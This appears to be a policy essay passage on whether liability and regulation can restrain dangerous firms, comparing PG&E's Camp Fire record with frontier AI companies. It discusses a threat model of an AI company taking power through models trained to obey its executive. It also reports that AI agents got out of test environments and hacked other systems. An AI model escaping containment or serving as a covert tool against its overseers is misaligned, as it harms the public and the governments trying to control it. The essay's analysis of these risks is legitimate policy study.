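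On 8 November 2018, a worn hook on a PG&E transmission tower broke and dropped a live cable against the steel. The sparks started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. The hook was almost a century old. State investigators concluded that a worker who climbed the tower could have seen the wear, and that PG&E hadn't sent anyone up to inspect it since at least 2001.

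PG&E filed for bankruptcy two months later and said its liabilities from recent wildfires might exceed $30 billion. Its shares had been worth about $25 billion just before the fire, so it was barely judgment-proof in Shavell's sense. A company with that much to lose should still have wanted to replace a worn hook, so limited assets explain little here. It seems more likely that nobody with the authority to replace the hook knew about it, and that regulators relied too much on the company's own inspections. Liability can give a firm a reason to prevent fires, but it doesn't ensure that the firm is competent enough to do so.

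PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and paid a fine of about $3.5 million. Nobody went to prison. The company settled with individual victims of this and earlier fires for $13.5 billion, but paid half of that in its own shares, so compensation for thousands of people who had lost their homes depended partly on its share price. The trust that held the shares eventually paid roughly 70% of what it had judged the claims to be worth.

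In 2019 California created a $21 billion wildfire fund to keep its other utilities from going bankrupt. Customers and the utilities' shareholders each pay half. The fund covers claims above $1 billion a year. A utility has to pay the money back only if regulators find that it acted unreasonably, and even then the law normally caps the repayment. This protects victims better than PG&E's shares did. But if a utility could prevent a $10 billion fire and expects regulators to excuse it, the fund reduces the amount it has at stake from $10 billion to $1 billion.

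Even without a law, the state can weaken a firm's incentive to prevent disasters if the firm expects a rescue. In *Regulating Chemical Plant Security*, the security expert Bruce Schneier notes that the owner of a chemical plant may hope for a government rescue like the one airlines received after the attacks of September 2001. An AI company that the army and much of the economy rely on could reasonably hope for the same.

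PG&E did change after the fire, and in October 2019 it cut power to more than two million people during dry, windy weather so that its lines couldn't start fires. The shutoffs probably prevented some fires, but they shifted part of the burden to customers, including people who needed electricity for medical equipment and had no other supplier. The company's record is a reason not to assume that regulation and liability will be enough. It doesn't show that they had no effect, because there was no unregulated PG&E to compare it with.

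### Whether an AI company could outgrow the law

PG&E could never have defied California, however badly it ran its power lines. Hanson's argument depends on AI companies being equally unable to defy the state. The blog Planned Obsolescence explains how that might change. The leading companies are now within a few months of one another, so each one's models can help to check the others'. If AI starts to speed up AI research enormously, a lead of a few months will mean a much larger gap in capability.

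Suppose two companies are three months apart. If some measure of capability doubles every year, the leader's AI is 19% more capable by that measure. If it doubles every month, the leader's AI is eight times as capable. Police and soldiers might then have no adequate defence against the leader's AI except that same AI. If the company had trained its models to obey its chief executive, a government that used them would in effect be relying on double agents. Or the company could sell nothing and use its best models to develop weapons.

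In the 2023 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson lists what such a takeover would require. One venture would have to find an extremely powerful innovation and stop everyone else from using it. Its AI would have to become better than all others at nearly everything, manage its own enormous growth, and act as an agent with its own plans instead of as a tool. He accepts that this is logically possible, but notes that even the industrial revolution advanced large parts of the world together. He also expects any transition to last about a decade, leaving time for tests to reveal problems.

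Some of these conditions look easier to meet for a company that wants power than for an AI that escapes its owners. The company's AI can remain an obedient tool because the executives supply the plans. The company also has to outmatch only the officials who might stop it, not the whole world economy. Keeping the innovation from rivals is still a serious obstacle, and the best reason to doubt the scenario as long as several companies remain closely matched.

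Another reply is that governments wouldn't allow it. The LessWrong writer testdrivenzen thinks people who work on AI often treat governments as bystanders to a competition between companies. A company that "won" would still have to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI later. That would mean taking control of every government on Earth, and governments would have little reason to let it.

States do have a great advantage in force. A data centre is a large building with an address and a power line, and the police can arrest the people who run it. But this reply shows only that governments would want to stop the company. They would also have to notice in time, agree that the threat was real and be able to manage without the company's products. Prigozhin's men took over a Russian military headquarters even though Russia had one of the world's largest armies and its government knew he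 was angry. The reply is much weaker when a company prepares inside models that officials never see than when it needs months of visible preparation.

*Planned Obsolescence* suggests making companies sell any model they use internally, so that nobody has a secret advantage. It also suggests requiring models to obey the law before their owners, with controls to stop a chief executive from secretly training them to do otherwise. Outside inspectors would have to check compliance with both rules. A duty to sell would be hard to combine with caution, since OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly holding back their strongest models because the models are difficult to control. The companies would have to release those models or stop using them. Stopping would be safer, but the rule doesn't ensure that a company racing its competitors would choose it.

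### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The American government tested its power over a frontier developer, Anthropic, in early 2026. Anthropic wanted limits on how the military could use its model, Claude, including for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon wouldn't accept them. OpenAI announced its own deal with the military. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, said he was labelling Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which can shut a company out of military work. Goldman reports in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* (2026) that Anthropic's Dario Amodei then called OpenAI's messaging "mendacious" in a memo to his staff.

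This is fairly good evidence for Hanson's premise. An official could threaten one of the most advanced AI companies in the world with serious losses, and the company could not make a comparable threat in return. A rival was also willing to take the work, so under the rule about mutual dependence, the Pentagon had a substitute. If Anthropic had been years ahead of OpenAI, Hegseth would have had to either accept Anthropic's terms or have the military fight with worse tools.

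Even so, the government depended on Anthropic more than the label suggests. During the dispute, American forces were using a targeting system that included Claude to help pick targets in Iran, according to a Washington Post report that Goldman describes. The label also evidently didn't put off most of Anthropic's customers. The company's revenue was running at a little over $19 billion a year in early March, and its $17 billion in the third quarter amounts to an annual rate of $68 billion.

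The dispute is much weaker evidence that the state will restrain AI companies for the public's benefit. The Pentagon punished Anthropic for insisting on limits and gave the business to the company that accepted a deal. People who think autonomous weapons are dangerous would say the state was pushing in the wrong direction. Others would reply that an elected government should decide how its army fights, and that a private company with a veto would itself be a worrying concentration of power. Either way, Hanson's premise is only that law is stronger than the firm, which doesn't imply that officials will use that strength to prevent accidents.

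### Europe's powers over AI models

European officials have powers aimed more directly at safety. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their makers, The Next Web reported that month. It doesn't have to wait for a victim to sue. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, 3% of a year's turnover would be about $2 billion, far more than any fine OSHA proposed for Union Carbide.

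The Commission may soon use these powers. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

The Commission has the least power over models that developers use only internally, which may be the most dangerous ones. Some lawyers argue that the law's exemption for research covers this kind of testing, according to an October report in The Next Web. If they are right, the Commission could act against a model on sale in Paris but perhaps not against a stronger one that its maker uses only in California. A ban on sales also threatens a company only as long as it wants European customers. Such a ban would have worked better on a business like PG&E, which earns its money from the people it might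 harm, than on a developer that keeps its best models for itself.

### The case against extraordinary intervention

If ordinary law can't reach hidden models, governments may be tempted to take emergency powers over AI. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue against this in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call an intervention more extraordinary the more it restricts people over harms that haven't happened, burdens companies not directly responsible for the harm, and relies on orders from the executive instead of normal lawmaking. They think each of these features calls for a stronger justification, though they don't reject all such measures.

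Their main example is the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which has taken treaties, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. It worked to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no bottleneck that tight. The basic techniques are widely known, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. A government that wanted to keep dangerous capabilities out of circulation would therefore have to impose stricter and stricter controls, from reviewing new models to licensing them, banning open ones and perhaps restricting researchers' travel.

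They also point to past mistakes. In the 1990s the American government treated encryption software as an arms export and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. It later dropped most of these controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Hanson similarly argues in his 2023 post that regulation inspired by nightmare scenarios has kept most of nuclear power's potential from being realised.

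Kapoor and Narayanan would rather put the effort into resilience, the ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. Governments could pay people to find security flaws in hospitals and power grids, and could make companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders. These defences help no matter whose AI the attacker uses. They admit that resilience needs many agencies to cooperate and legislators to fund them, and that the American government does this badly. The government can much more easily issue an order to a few AI companies.

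Kapoor and Narayanan's argument for resilience is persuasive about criminals who misuse a model that everyone can get. Better defences at Hugging Face and RubyGems would also have helped against OpenAI's agents. But OpenAI's own agents carried out those attacks, so it is hard to describe the company as only the maker of a tool. Resilience also offers much less protection from a company whose private models are far ahead of the ones the defenders have. Kapoor and Narayanan claim that others catch up within months, but this reduces the danger only if the gap stays that short.

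Kapoor and Narayanan have good reason to worry about what officials would do with new powers, and they list Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk among the signs of excessive control. A licensing office set up to stop dangerous models could as easily be used to punish a company for refusing military work. Some kinds of oversight carry less of that risk. Kapoor and Narayanan note that people on both sides of the debate support transparency rules and audits, and California's lottery for choosing which firms to inspect is a modest example of the same approach. Legislators had written the rules in advance and firms were chosen at random, so an official who disliked a company had little say in whether an inspector came.
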